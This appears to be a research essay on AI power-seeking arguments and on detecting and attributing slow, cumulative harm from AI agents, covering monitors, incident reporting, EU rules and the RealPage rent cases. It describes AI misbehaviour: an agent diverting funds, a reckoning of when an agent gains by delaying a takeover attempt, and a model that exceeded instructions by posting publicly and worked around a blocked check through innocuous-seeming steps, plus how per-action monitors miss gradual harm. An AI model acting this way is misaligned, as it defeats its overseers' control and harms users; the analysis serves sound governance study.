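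Resources that pass to owners may also be hard to take back, even if no agent resists. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI companies' staff, service firms, infrastructure providers and others whose income depends on AI's growth. They would have money, political influence and a common interest in defending the systems against the opposition he expects.

"Power" is similarly ambiguous. Thorstad notes that in Turner and colleagues' theorems, it means being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in this sense.

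### A loyal agent that buys up scarce capacity

Suppose five food companies share a city's 100 units of cold storage. Each company needs 20 units and pays €10 per unit per week. One company's agent has instructions to avoid shortages, so it rents 40 units on a long contract at that price. The 20 spare units cost €200 a week and prevent expected losses of €300, so the company is €100 better off.

The other four companies now compete for 60 units. If the price rises to €14, they pay €240 a week more for the space they still get and go without 20 units. The warehouses receive the €240, so the loss to society comes from the space that stands empty.

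The instrumental-convergence argument predicts the purchase, because spare capacity helps with many goals and a longer planning horizon can make a larger reserve worthwhile. It doesn't predict a loss of control, since the agent would give up the space if its owner told it to. The sociotechnical argument predicts that the purchase will harm outsiders and that competitors will copy the agent.

If all five agents request 40 units each, they request 200 in total, but only 100 exist. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this competitive resource overreach and distinguishes it from monopolisation, in which a few agents capture most of a scarce resource. A competition authority could act against a company that hoards the resource, but no single company is to blame when all the agents request too much.

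Language models behave this way in at least some tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which models given neutral instructions quickly used up a shared resource in most rounds, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy.

### A misaligned agent stopped after a day

Suppose a company's accounting agent has a badly wrong goal. On Monday it starts moving money into an account it controls. On Tuesday the company notices, switches the agent off and recovers the money.

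This case supports the instrumental-convergence argument's claim about motive, because the agent took money that nobody had asked it to take. It counts against the claim that such agents would win, but only for agents of about this ability and patience. Suppose an attempt to take control has a 5% chance of success now and a 60% chance in a year. With monthly discounting, an agent does better to wait if its effective horizon is longer than about five months and it expects to still be running in a year. Agents caught on the first day are therefore likely to be less patient than the most worrying ones, so a long record of quick catches is only mildly reassuring.

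The sociotechnical argument predicts little harm here, because nobody comes to depend on an agent in a day. But it helps explain why the company could stop the agent so easily. A hospital group that needed two years to move its contracts elsewhere might keep a suspect agent running while it looked for a fix.

### A thousand short-sighted systems with one flaw

Suppose a thousand pharmacies use the same ordering system, which plans only one day ahead. A flaw makes every order 2% too small. Each pharmacy starts with a spare day's stock, which covers the shortfall for 50 days, so customers notice nothing at first. After that, every pharmacy is 2% short each day. If only one pharmacy had the flaw, its customers could go to another, but here the others are short too.

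The harm is delayed, cumulative and systemic. The sociotechnical argument predicts it, because each pharmacy had good reason to choose a cheap and popular system. Kasirzadeh's gradual pathway also starts with local disruptions of this sort. The instrumental-convergence argument does not predict the harm, because no system here has a goal that extends beyond the next day's order.

Using different systems could protect the pharmacies from a shared flaw, but the same diversity could make things worse for companies competing over cold storage. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that when agents compete for a scarce resource, a greater diversity of models makes dangerous overload worse, as does reinforcement learning. Each agent in that study decided whether to use the resource without knowing its capacity.

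### A far-sighted agent that respects limits

Suppose a factory agent plans decades ahead, and its objective counts output in points and subtracts 1,000 points whenever the agent breaks a limit that people have set. Breaking one particular limit would raise output by 1 point a day from then on. That gain is worth as many points as there are days in the agent's effective horizon, so the agent breaks the limit if its horizon is longer than 1,000 days and otherwise respects it. The fixed penalty is then an example of rapid swamping, because enough extra output outweighs it.

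Designers could instead give the agent a rule that no gain can outweigh. The rule would hold however far ahead the agent plans, but the agent might then refuse any action with even the slightest chance of breaking it.

If the limits hold and cover the right things, the instrumental-convergence argument no longer predicts a catastrophe. The agent would still collect whatever useful means the limits allowed, but it wouldn't go beyond them, just as Thorstad could use more money but doesn't rob banks to get it.

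According to the sociotechnical argument, people will hand more work to such an agent because they trust it, and may forget how to do that work themselves, while competitors will exploit its restraint. Suppose one of the five food companies uses an agent that requests only the 20 units it needs, while the other four agents request 40 each. If the warehouses divide the space in proportion to requests, the restrained agent gets about 11 units and the others get about 22 each. Its owner runs short and has a reason to switch to one that requests more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore concludes that a framework shared by all the participants has to enforce the controls. One such control would be a cap on how much space each company can reserve.

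Großmann argues more generally that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned agents can form a group that behaves badly. He describes a study of models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in which organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but performed worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

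The cold-storage example suggests a limit to his point. If all five agents gave enough weight to the other companies' losses, each would ask for 20 units and the problem would disappear. Better goals could therefore prevent some collective harm, but no company gains by being the first to adopt them.

### Motive and opportunity

The two arguments can be combined, since an agent could have instrumental reasons to seek power and gain the opportunity through ordinary adoption. Organisations give agents budgets, passwords and permissions because this is useful, and then come to depend on the agents. An agent with a badly wrong goal would not have to seize much, because people would already have given it most of the access it needed. It could therefore do great damage with less capability than the instrumental-convergence argument usually assumes. But the combined argument still depends on the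 goal being badly wrong, so Thorstad's objections apply to it as well.

Joining the arguments also hides a disagreement about remedies. Let m be the chance that agents have badly wrong goals, and d the share of important work that people have delegated to agents they can't quickly stop. Suppose a takeover would cost up to 1,000 units, depending on how much people have delegated, and that dependence itself costs up to 20, even if every agent is loyal:

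Expected loss = m × d × 1,000 + d × 20

| Situation | m | d | Expected loss from takeover | Loss from dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 50% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| People delegate half as much | 10% | 25% | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| All agents have good goals | 0% | 50% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Goals improve, and people delegate everything | 6% | 100% | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The numbers are invented and leave out the benefits of delegation, but they illustrate why people who accept both arguments could still disagree. Perfecting the agents' goals does more good than halving delegation, but a partial improvement can make things worse if it persuades people to delegate more. If delegation doubles, the total loss falls only if m drops below 4%.

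The same disagreement affects when a pause in AI development could end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Großmann quotes it, wants development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann thinks waiting for a solution delays measures that people need now. In his view, safety has to be re-established at every level, from the single agent to the society that uses it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly places much of the work against gradual loss of control in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

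Both arguments support some of the same remedies. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking and limiting computing power to slow the growth of agency, and requiring official approval before a system is released, as with new drugs. They also suggest barring systems above a certain threshold of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and health care. The threshold would keep out agents that might seek power and stop hospitals from depending on them. But it would also exclude the far-sighted agent that respects limits, and would probably allow the pharmacies' flawed ordering system.

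## Detecting delayed and cumulative harm

The pharmacies' ordering system would pass a check of any single order, because an order that is 2% too small looks like normal variation. An inspector would have to add up the orders and compare the total with sales to find the shortfall. Many controls on AI systems examine one action or one task at a time, so they are poorly suited to finding harm that builds up or arrives late.

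### What checks on single actions miss

Suppose a company lets an agent set prices but blocks any increase above 1%. The agent raises prices by 0.5% a week. Every change passes, and after a year prices are 30% higher. A limit on the total increase would catch this. With a limit of 5% a year, the agent would reach it in week 10. But someone has to decide in advance which totals to track, and a company that profits from higher prices has little reason to track how much they have risen.

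The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use has the same gap. It counts broken rules task by task, so it misses small damage that breaks no rule but adds up across tasks.

Harm may also occur where the system's log does not record it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild example. During an internal evaluation, a model found a faster way to train a small language model, which is the aim of a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, but it also found the contest's instructions and submitted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The first model's log would not show those entries. The idea that spread was useful, but flawed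 code could spread the same way.

Even with good data on outcomes, researchers may have no unaffected group for comparison. Suppose rent-setting software raises rents by €50 a month in the flats it covers, and the city's other landlords follow with increases of €40. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of €10, although every tenant is paying at least €40 more. Once all landlords use the software, there is no comparison group. Researchers could compare current rents with those from before the software was introduced, but wages, interest rates and the number of flats will have changed too.

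### How many people a test needs

Suppose a system raises the share of its users who suffer some bad outcome, such as missing a loan payment, from 2.0% to 2.2%. Researchers compare a group that uses the system with one that does not. A standard formula gives the number of people they need in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a system with no effect would produce a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of finding a real effect of this size, at 80%. The required sample is about 81,000 people in each group.

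In groups of about 81,000 people each, about 1,620 people would have the bad outcome without the system and 1,782 with it. The difference is 162. If the system had no effect, chance would produce a gap of more than 113 about one time in 20. With 10,000 people in each group, the test would miss the effect more than four times in five, though the same effect would harm 20,000 people if ten million used the system.

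| Rise in the bad outcome | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2.0% to 4.0% | 1,100 |
| 2.0% to 2.2% | 81,000 |
| 2.0% to 2.1% | 315,000 |
| 2.0% to 2.05% | 1.25 million |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. This becomes a serious problem when the system keeps changing. If the effect takes a year to appear and the developer replaces the model every three months, people will have used four versions by then, and the result will reflect a mixture of them. If only one version was harmful, and the harm is proportional to the time people spent using it, the rise is 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.2, and the test needs 1.25 million people in each group.

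Researchers could avoid this dilution by keeping one group on the same version all year, but by the end they would be testing a version that everyone else had stopped using nine months earlier.

### Reviewing whole sequences of actions

OpenAI's post describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a check blocked the attempt, it continued through steps that each looked acceptable on their own. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and assesses the outcome they are leading to.

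The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. The size of the improvement is unclear because the company published no figures and the model may not have acted the same way in each replay. The test also used situations that had already caused trouble, so it is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that is too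 short a period to reveal slow harm.

A monitor of this kind is meant to catch an agent that works around a limit. The pricing agent stays within its 1% cap, so the monitor would not flag it unless someone had also configured the monitor to track the yearly total. If the company restarts the agent every morning, a year of its work is split into 365 short sequences, and a reviewer who reads them one by one will see nothing unusual.

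Detecting delayed and cumulative harm requires good records. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs that record which version was running, along with measures of how complete the logs are. Even with such logs, a reviewer may not find a single decisive mistake. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually.

Broader monitoring also produces more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one session in a thousand and a company runs 200,000 sessions a day, its staff have to check 200 false alarms daily. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that this burden will probably grow as AI systems and their monitors do. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

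### Holdout groups and staggered releases

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of people who keep the old system, or have none, while everyone else gets the new one. Outside factors such as wages and interest rates then affect both groups alike, so researchers can more confidently attribute a lasting difference in outcomes to the new system.

Large companies have enough users for this. With ten million users, a company could detect the rise from 2.0% to 2.2% by withholding the system from only about 39,000 of them, because the remaining users form a large comparison group. Keeping those 39,000 people away from similar systems for a year is harder. If half of them use a rival's product with the same effect, the measured difference is halved, and the company needs to withhold its system from about four times as many people.

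A company that runs a holdout also chooses what to measure. The maker of rent-setting software would probably compare revenue between landlords with and without the software, and higher rents would then count as a success. Even if it compared rents, a citywide increase would also affect tenants whose landlords didn't have the software, so the comparison could miss some of the increase.

Researchers can deal with this spillover by assigning whole cities to get the software or go without. But people in the same city have similar outcomes for many reasons, so 10,000 of them provide less information than 10,000 people from all over the country. The required number of people increases by a factor of:

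1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people measured in each city, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same city. With 10,000 people per city and a correlation of only 0.001, the factor is about 11, so the test would need around 90 cities in each group instead of eight.

In a staggered release, every region eventually gets the system, but at different times, ideally in random order. If one region gets it in January and another in July, and the harm appears after a year of use, the bad outcome should become more common in the first region the following January and in the second six months later. That pattern is fairly convincing evidence that the system caused the harm, even though both regions end up using it. If the second region never shows a rise, the rise in the first may have had another cause, or it may have come from an early version that only the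 first region used.

Releasing a system in one region six months before another is much more useful for detecting delayed harm than releasing it two weeks before, because the regions differ in access only during the gap. A company that releases a system everywhere on the same day loses this comparison and can't recreate it later.

### Outcome registries

Holdouts and staggered releases provide the comparison, but someone still has to record what happens to people. An outcome registry records outcomes regardless of their cause. For example, hospitals report tumours to cancer registries, and courts keep records of evictions. Registries can follow people for decades and include those who have never used the AI system, such as tenants.

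A registry is far more useful if researchers can link it to records of who was exposed to which system and when. Suppose 10% of a population uses the system that raises the rate of the bad outcome by 0.2 percentage points, but the registry doesn't show who they are. The rate in the whole population rises only from 2.00% to 2.02%. To detect that rise by comparing two years, researchers would need about 7.7 million people in each year, even if nothing else had changed between them. With exposure records, they could compare users with non-users, and 81,000 people in each group would be enough.

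Keeping such records conflicts with privacy. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies collect only the data they need, but acknowledge that this can leave too little detail to trace an incident. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days and an effect takes a year to appear, nobody can link the people affected to the version they used.

Linking records does not by itself make the comparison fair. Landlords may buy rent-setting software mainly in neighbourhoods where rents are already rising, which would make the software look worse than it is. Registries are therefore most informative when chance determines who gets the system, through a randomised holdout or staggered release.

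### Incident databases and near misses

Some definitions of an AI incident exclude slow harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a broader definition that covers a "circumstance or series of events". Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open question when an incident begins and ends, and how to count one spread over many people or many copies of a model.

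Developers' own monitoring often misses problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors found the rest. They argue that reports from affected people may be the only way to detect some diffuse harms. Reporting works when people can recognise that something is wrong, as when a lender suddenly rejects a whole neighbourhood. It would fail in the example with 81,000 users, because none of the 1,782 people with the bad outcome could tell whether they were among the extra 162.

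Existing databases also have little support from industry. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. They also compare reporting in nine safety-critical industries. The pesticide industry is especially relevant to slow harm, because pesticides can affect both the farm workers who handle them and consumers far away. Doctors, poison control centres, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies all contribute information, so detection does not depend on the manufacturer or any one victim.

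Many safety-critical industries also record near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording them in AI. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, covers some near misses. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, whether or not anyone is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

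It's less obvious what would count as a near miss when harm is cumulative. One candidate is the pricing agent that someone stops in week 10, before customers have paid much extra. Other companies could learn which total to track from a report of that case, but no rule in these examples would require such a report.

Reporting forms can also be poorly suited to slow harm. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that asks when an incident started, when someone detected it and when it ended, and lets reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Those options are sensible for harm with no clear beginning, but the template defines the end as the date when the system returned to normal functioning. People may suffer delayed harm long after that date, and a system that worked as intended has no such date because it never stopped functioning normally.

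### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one purpose of this reporting is to reveal "potentially harmful patterns" early. But the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as documented. A credit-scoring system that works as documented but slowly pushes borrowers into debt might not fit either description.

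The duty also applies only if the incident caused the harm, directly or indirectly, meaning that the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. In the 81,000-person example, each of the 1,782 people would probably have had the bad outcome anyway, so no individual case would meet this test. Comparing the groups would still show that the system had harmed about 162 people.

Under the draft, property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count as serious. Seriousness also depends on the scale and scope of the harm, but the draft doesn't explain whether authorities should add up a million losses of 1% each.

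Breaches of fundamental rights are the reporting category that best fits cumulative harm. The European Commission wants providers to report only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. This kind of breach can emerge across thousands of decisions without a single decisive event. But the rule covers only violations of the law, so it excludes cumulative harm that is lawful.

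Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A provider that never measures outcomes may never become aware of slow harm, so the deadline may never start. Until it informs the authorities, a provider investigating an incident must also not alter the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes. But if a new model comes out every three months, the harmful version may be gone before anyone suspects a problem.

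The Commission wants to align its approach with the OECD's where possible, so it could fix part of this by adopting the OECD phrase "series of events". It has time to do so, because the duty doesn't apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to Latvia's central bank.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about how providers monitor models already on the market (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Even abrupt incidents may fall outside the reporting rules. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the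 Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Individuals can also complain to the AI Office. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they must identify themselves, describe an incident and suspect a violation of the Act. A borrower whose risk of default has risen slightly has no incident to describe. An employee who has seen the company's figures for all borrowers is much better placed to report the harm, and insiders can do so anonymously through a separate AI Office tool.

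### The comparison with drug safety

Drug regulators have long looked for harm that appears after a product goes on sale, because trials before approval are too small to detect all of it. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. Regulators therefore let doctors and patients report suspected side effects without proving the cause. Wei and Heim mention the US system, MedWatch, as a model for AI because it offers different reporting formats to different groups.

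Such reports work better when the harm is rare without the drug. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy, while none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Eight cases were enough to reveal the harm, even though it had taken well over a decade to appear and affected people who had never chosen to take the drug.

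The harm from the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was harder to detect because heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that people taking it had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at about twice the rate of people taking a placebo.

The same percentage-point increase in a bad outcome is easier to detect when the outcome is normally rare. Under the formula for group size, detecting a rise of 0.2 percentage points takes about 81,000 people in each group if the outcome normally affects 2% of people, but only about 4,300 if it normally affects 0.01%. Many of the harms people fear from AI agents, such as higher rents, debt or anxiety, are common and have many causes. They resemble heart attacks more than rare cancers, so spontaneous reports are likely to miss them and controlled comparisons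 matter more.

Such comparisons are easier for drugs than for software, for two reasons. A prescription records who received which drug and at what dose, but an applicant may never learn that software scored them. Most drugs also mainly affect the people who take them, so everyone else can serve as a comparison group. Rent-setting software, by contrast, changes the market even for tenants whose landlords don't use it.

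A drug's molecule stays the same, so ten years of safety reports describe one product. An AI model replaced every three months would go through 40 versions in that time. Flu vaccines are a closer comparison, since manufacturers regularly change the strains and regulators still track their safety from season to season. That works because successive vaccines are made in much the same way. A new AI model may have different training, tools and permissions, so a good safety record for the previous version is weaker evidence that the next one is safe.

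## Attributing delayed and cumulative harm

A controlled comparison can show that a system has harmed its users as a group. Anyone who wants compensation, or wants to fix the system, usually needs to know more. Attribution means establishing which system, action or party caused a harm, and how much of it. It involves three questions:

- Did the use of AI cause the harm at all, or would it have happened anyway?
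- If AI use caused it, which system, version or action was responsible?
- How much of the harm did each contributor cause?

Whether AI caused a harm, which system caused it, and how much each system contributed are questions that each need different evidence. Comparing cities with and without pricing software can show whether the software raised prices, but not whose software did. A log can show which agent deleted a file, but not whether the disk was about to fail anyway. Two companies may also agree that both their agents contributed but disagree about how much each one did.

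### When removing one cause changes nothing

Courts normally ask whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act, which lawyers call the but-for test. The test works well when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, but it fails when more acts contributed to the harm than were needed to cause it.

Suppose a town's bank branch will close if it loses 30 customers, and 40 customers each have a finance agent that moves their savings to a bank that pays more interest. The branch closes. If any one agent had done nothing, 39 customers would still have left, so by the but-for test no agent caused the closure. This harm is easy to notice, unlike the pain each torturer adds in Parfit's case of the torturers, so the only difficulty is that no single contribution was necessary.

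Legal philosophers have proposed a better test for such cases, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Any 30 of the 40 withdrawals were enough to close the branch, and within a set of 30 each one was necessary, so all 40 were causes. Minnesota's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1920, after a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The court allowed a jury to hold the railway liable if the engine's fire was a substantial factor, even if the other fire would have done the same damage on its own.

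When causes interact, the but-for test also assigns shares of harm that don't add up to the total. Take the earlier formula for two interacting contributions, H = a + b + kab, with a = 2, b = 3 and k = 1. The total harm is 11. Without the first contribution it would be 3, so the first contribution's share is 8. Without the second it would be 2, so the second's share is 9. The two shares add up to 17, which is more than the total harm, whereas in the bank example they add up to zero.

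The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over every possible order. One contribution adds 2 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 5. The other adds 3 or 9, an average of 6, and the two shares sum to the total of 11. In the bank example, each agent gets a fortieth of the harm. This is a reasonable convention for dividing the cost, but a court might prefer to charge more to a company that knew about the interaction.

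### Certain for the group, unlikely for each person

Suppose again that a system raises the share of its users who miss a loan payment from 2.0% to 2.2%. Among a million users, 22,000 miss a payment instead of 20,000. Chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 300, so researchers who know the normal rate can be practically certain that the system caused about 2,000 cases. But if nothing distinguishes those 2,000 people from the others, the chance that the system caused any particular case is 2,000/22,000, or about 9%.

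If RR is the risk with the system divided by the risk without it, the general formula is:

Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Here RR is 1.1. Civil courts generally require claimants to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm, and the probability exceeds 50% only when RR is above 2. All 22,000 people would therefore lose if they sued individually on this evidence, and the developer would pay nothing for the 2,000 cases it caused.

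The 9% figure holds only if the system prevented no missed payments. If it prevented 1,000, it must have caused 3,000 to produce the same total, and the probability rises to 14%. The system might also have harmed some borrowers by making them miss a payment earlier than they otherwise would have. A count over several years would not include these borrowers as extra cases.

Better records can change the result. Suppose all the extra cases occur among 50,000 users with irregular incomes, of whom 1,000 would normally miss a payment and 3,000 now do. For each of those 3,000 people, the probability that the system caused the missed payment is 67%, which is enough to win a claim. The other 19,000 people who missed a payment would know that the system probably didn't cause it.

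### Toxic exposure and market shares

Courts first faced this problem in cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995, a US federal appeals court considered claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. It required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, the same threshold as in the formula. Some US courts don't treat doubling as a strict rule, because facts about an individual can make a drug a more or less likely cause.

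English courts relaxed the causation test for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos while working for several employers, and medical evidence couldn't show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that an employer could be liable for materially increasing the risk. In 2006 it limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk, but Parliament soon restored full liability for mesothelioma.

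This approach helps with the question of which party caused a harm, but less with whether AI caused it at all. Nobody in *Fairchild* doubted that asbestos was responsible, whereas in the loan example most of the missed payments have nothing to do with the system.

Courts developed another solution in lawsuits over diethylstilbestrol, a hormone that caused rare cancers in the daughters of women who took it. Many companies had sold the same drug, and decades later the daughters couldn't tell which company's pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company was liable in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question. New York's highest court went further in 1989 and refused to excuse even companies that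 could prove this. Illinois rejected market-share liability altogether in 1990.

Market share is a good measure of each company's share of the harm only if the products are equally dangerous. Suppose company A has 800,000 users, and its system raises the rate of missed payments by 0.05 percentage points. Company B has 200,000 users, and its system raises the rate by 0.8 points. A causes 400 extra cases and B causes 1,600. Allocating liability by market share would make A liable for 80% of the harm when it caused 20%.

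A court could instead make a developer pay every affected user in proportion to the probability that its system caused their loss. If each missed payment costs €1,000, each of the 22,000 people gets about €91. The developer pays €2 million in total, which equals the harm it caused and so gives it the right incentive. But 20,000 people receive money for losses the system didn't cause, and the 2,000 people it harmed get less than a tenth of what they lost.

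### What rent-setting software did to rents

Rent-setting software is a real case that raises all three questions. In October 2022, ProPublica journalists Heather Vogell, Haru Coryne and Ryan Little reported that software from the Texas company RealPage might be pushing up rents. According to the Roosevelt Institute's summary of their findings, the software collects data such as occupancy rates, lease renewals and the rents that other participating landlords charge, and recommends a rent for each flat. Tenants would have had trouble discovering this themselves. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) points out that landlords don't have to disclose that a rent reflects a software recommendation.

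Rents rise for many reasons, so economists had to separate the software's effect from that of the housing market. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, worked out which management companies had adopted the software and compared their buildings with others in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They considered whether the software helped landlords respond faster to the market or recommended rents that would maximise the landlords' joint profit, as though they were coordinating.

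If the software makes landlords respond faster to the market, those who use it should lower rents in a recession and fill more flats, but if it helps them coordinate, they should keep rents high. From 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged less and had fewer empty flats than others in the same city and quality range, which is strong evidence that the software made them more responsive. From 2014 to 2016 they charged more and had more empty flats, but both explanations predict this in a recovery.

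Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. If the software only made landlords more responsive, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more landlords adopt it. Instead, landlords charged more and had lower occupancy where more of their neighbours used the same program. Rising costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so they also modelled how renters choose homes in ten cities and tested whether rents better fitted landlords who maximise their own profit or their joint profit.

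The assumption that users maximize joint profit fitted the data better among users of the same program. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of RealPage's YieldStar and users of LRO, a rival program until RealPage bought it in 2017. This helps answer the second question by linking the effect to sharing a particular program.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to rents in 2019 and affected 4.2 million flats. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for 4.2 million flats comes to about $1.26 billion a year. They did not see the algorithms, and they stress that they tested whether rents fit a model of joint profit, not whether landlords broke the law.

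A White House (2024) estimate put the cost of coordination higher, at about $70 a month on average for tenants in buildings that used the software. This estimate is not independent of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, because its technical appendix, CEA (2024), by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, takes its figures for renters' behaviour from an earlier version of that study. Coordination is profitable because, according to those figures, a typical building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 4.8% of its demand, but if all buildings raise rents together, demand falls by only about 1.9%.

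A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. A seller with constant costs c maximises profit at this price:

Price = c × e / (e − 1)

Here e is the percentage of demand lost when the price rises by 1%. If a quarter of the flats coordinate, and e falls a quarter of the way from 4.79 to 1.93, e becomes about 4.08. The most profitable price then rises by about 5%, or $73 on a rent of $1,500.

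Economists still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. One argument, published by PYMNTS, is that when most flats are occupied, a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so landlords gain less by coordinating. This could explain why the $25 estimate is fairly small. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effect of coordination from that of shared information, which can change rents even if every landlord competes.

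None of this required long-term planning. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model, no landlord gives up revenue now to earn more years later. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that even a simple procedure, which estimates demand and then sets the best price for that estimate, can push prices above the competitive level if its demand model is wrong. For example, if all landlords raise rents at once, few tenants leave any one building, so a program that ignores competitors' rents may underestimate how sensitive tenants are to rent. The case is therefore good evidence that shared software can cause systemic harm, but it doesn't show that a longer planning horizon makes such harm worse. The $25 estimate also doesn't show that the harm compounded, because it measures only the level of rents.

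### How the lawsuits were settled

US courts treat straightforward price-fixing as illegal in itself, so claimants don't have to prove that it harmed competition. The federal court in Tennessee that handled the tenants' lawsuits declined to apply this rule and chose the "rule of reason", under which claimants must prove such harm. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court's reasons included that landlords had started using the software at different times, had not communicated directly and had not fully delegated pricing to the algorithm. Partial delegation therefore made harm harder to attribute, and it was also one reason claimants had to prove harm.

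The US Justice Department and several states had also sued RealPage, and the department settled in November 2025. According to Nelson, in *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data to set rents and may train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a monitor. The company paid no fine or damages and admitted no wrongdoing. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The settlement restricts the practices through which the harm allegedly spread, but it does not establish how much harm there was.

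In October 2026, the Tennessee court approved settlements in which 41 landlords and management companies will pay tenants $359.9 million, also without admitting wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that each tenant's share will depend on the rent they paid and on an estimated overcharge of 2% to 13% in their local market. Tenants don't have to prove what their own rent would have been without the software. About $222 million will remain after lawyers' fees and other deductions, before the cost of administering the claims is subtracted.

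Some litigation continues after the settlements, including tenants' claims against RealPage and a separate case brought by the District of Columbia, in which a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). None of the settlements resolved whether the software raised rents.

### Linking an agent to its operator

Someone harmed by an AI agent on the internet may not know who runs it. An agent identifier is a label on an agent's messages or actions that names the system and a responsible party. It helps only if operators attach it and the services the agent uses record it.

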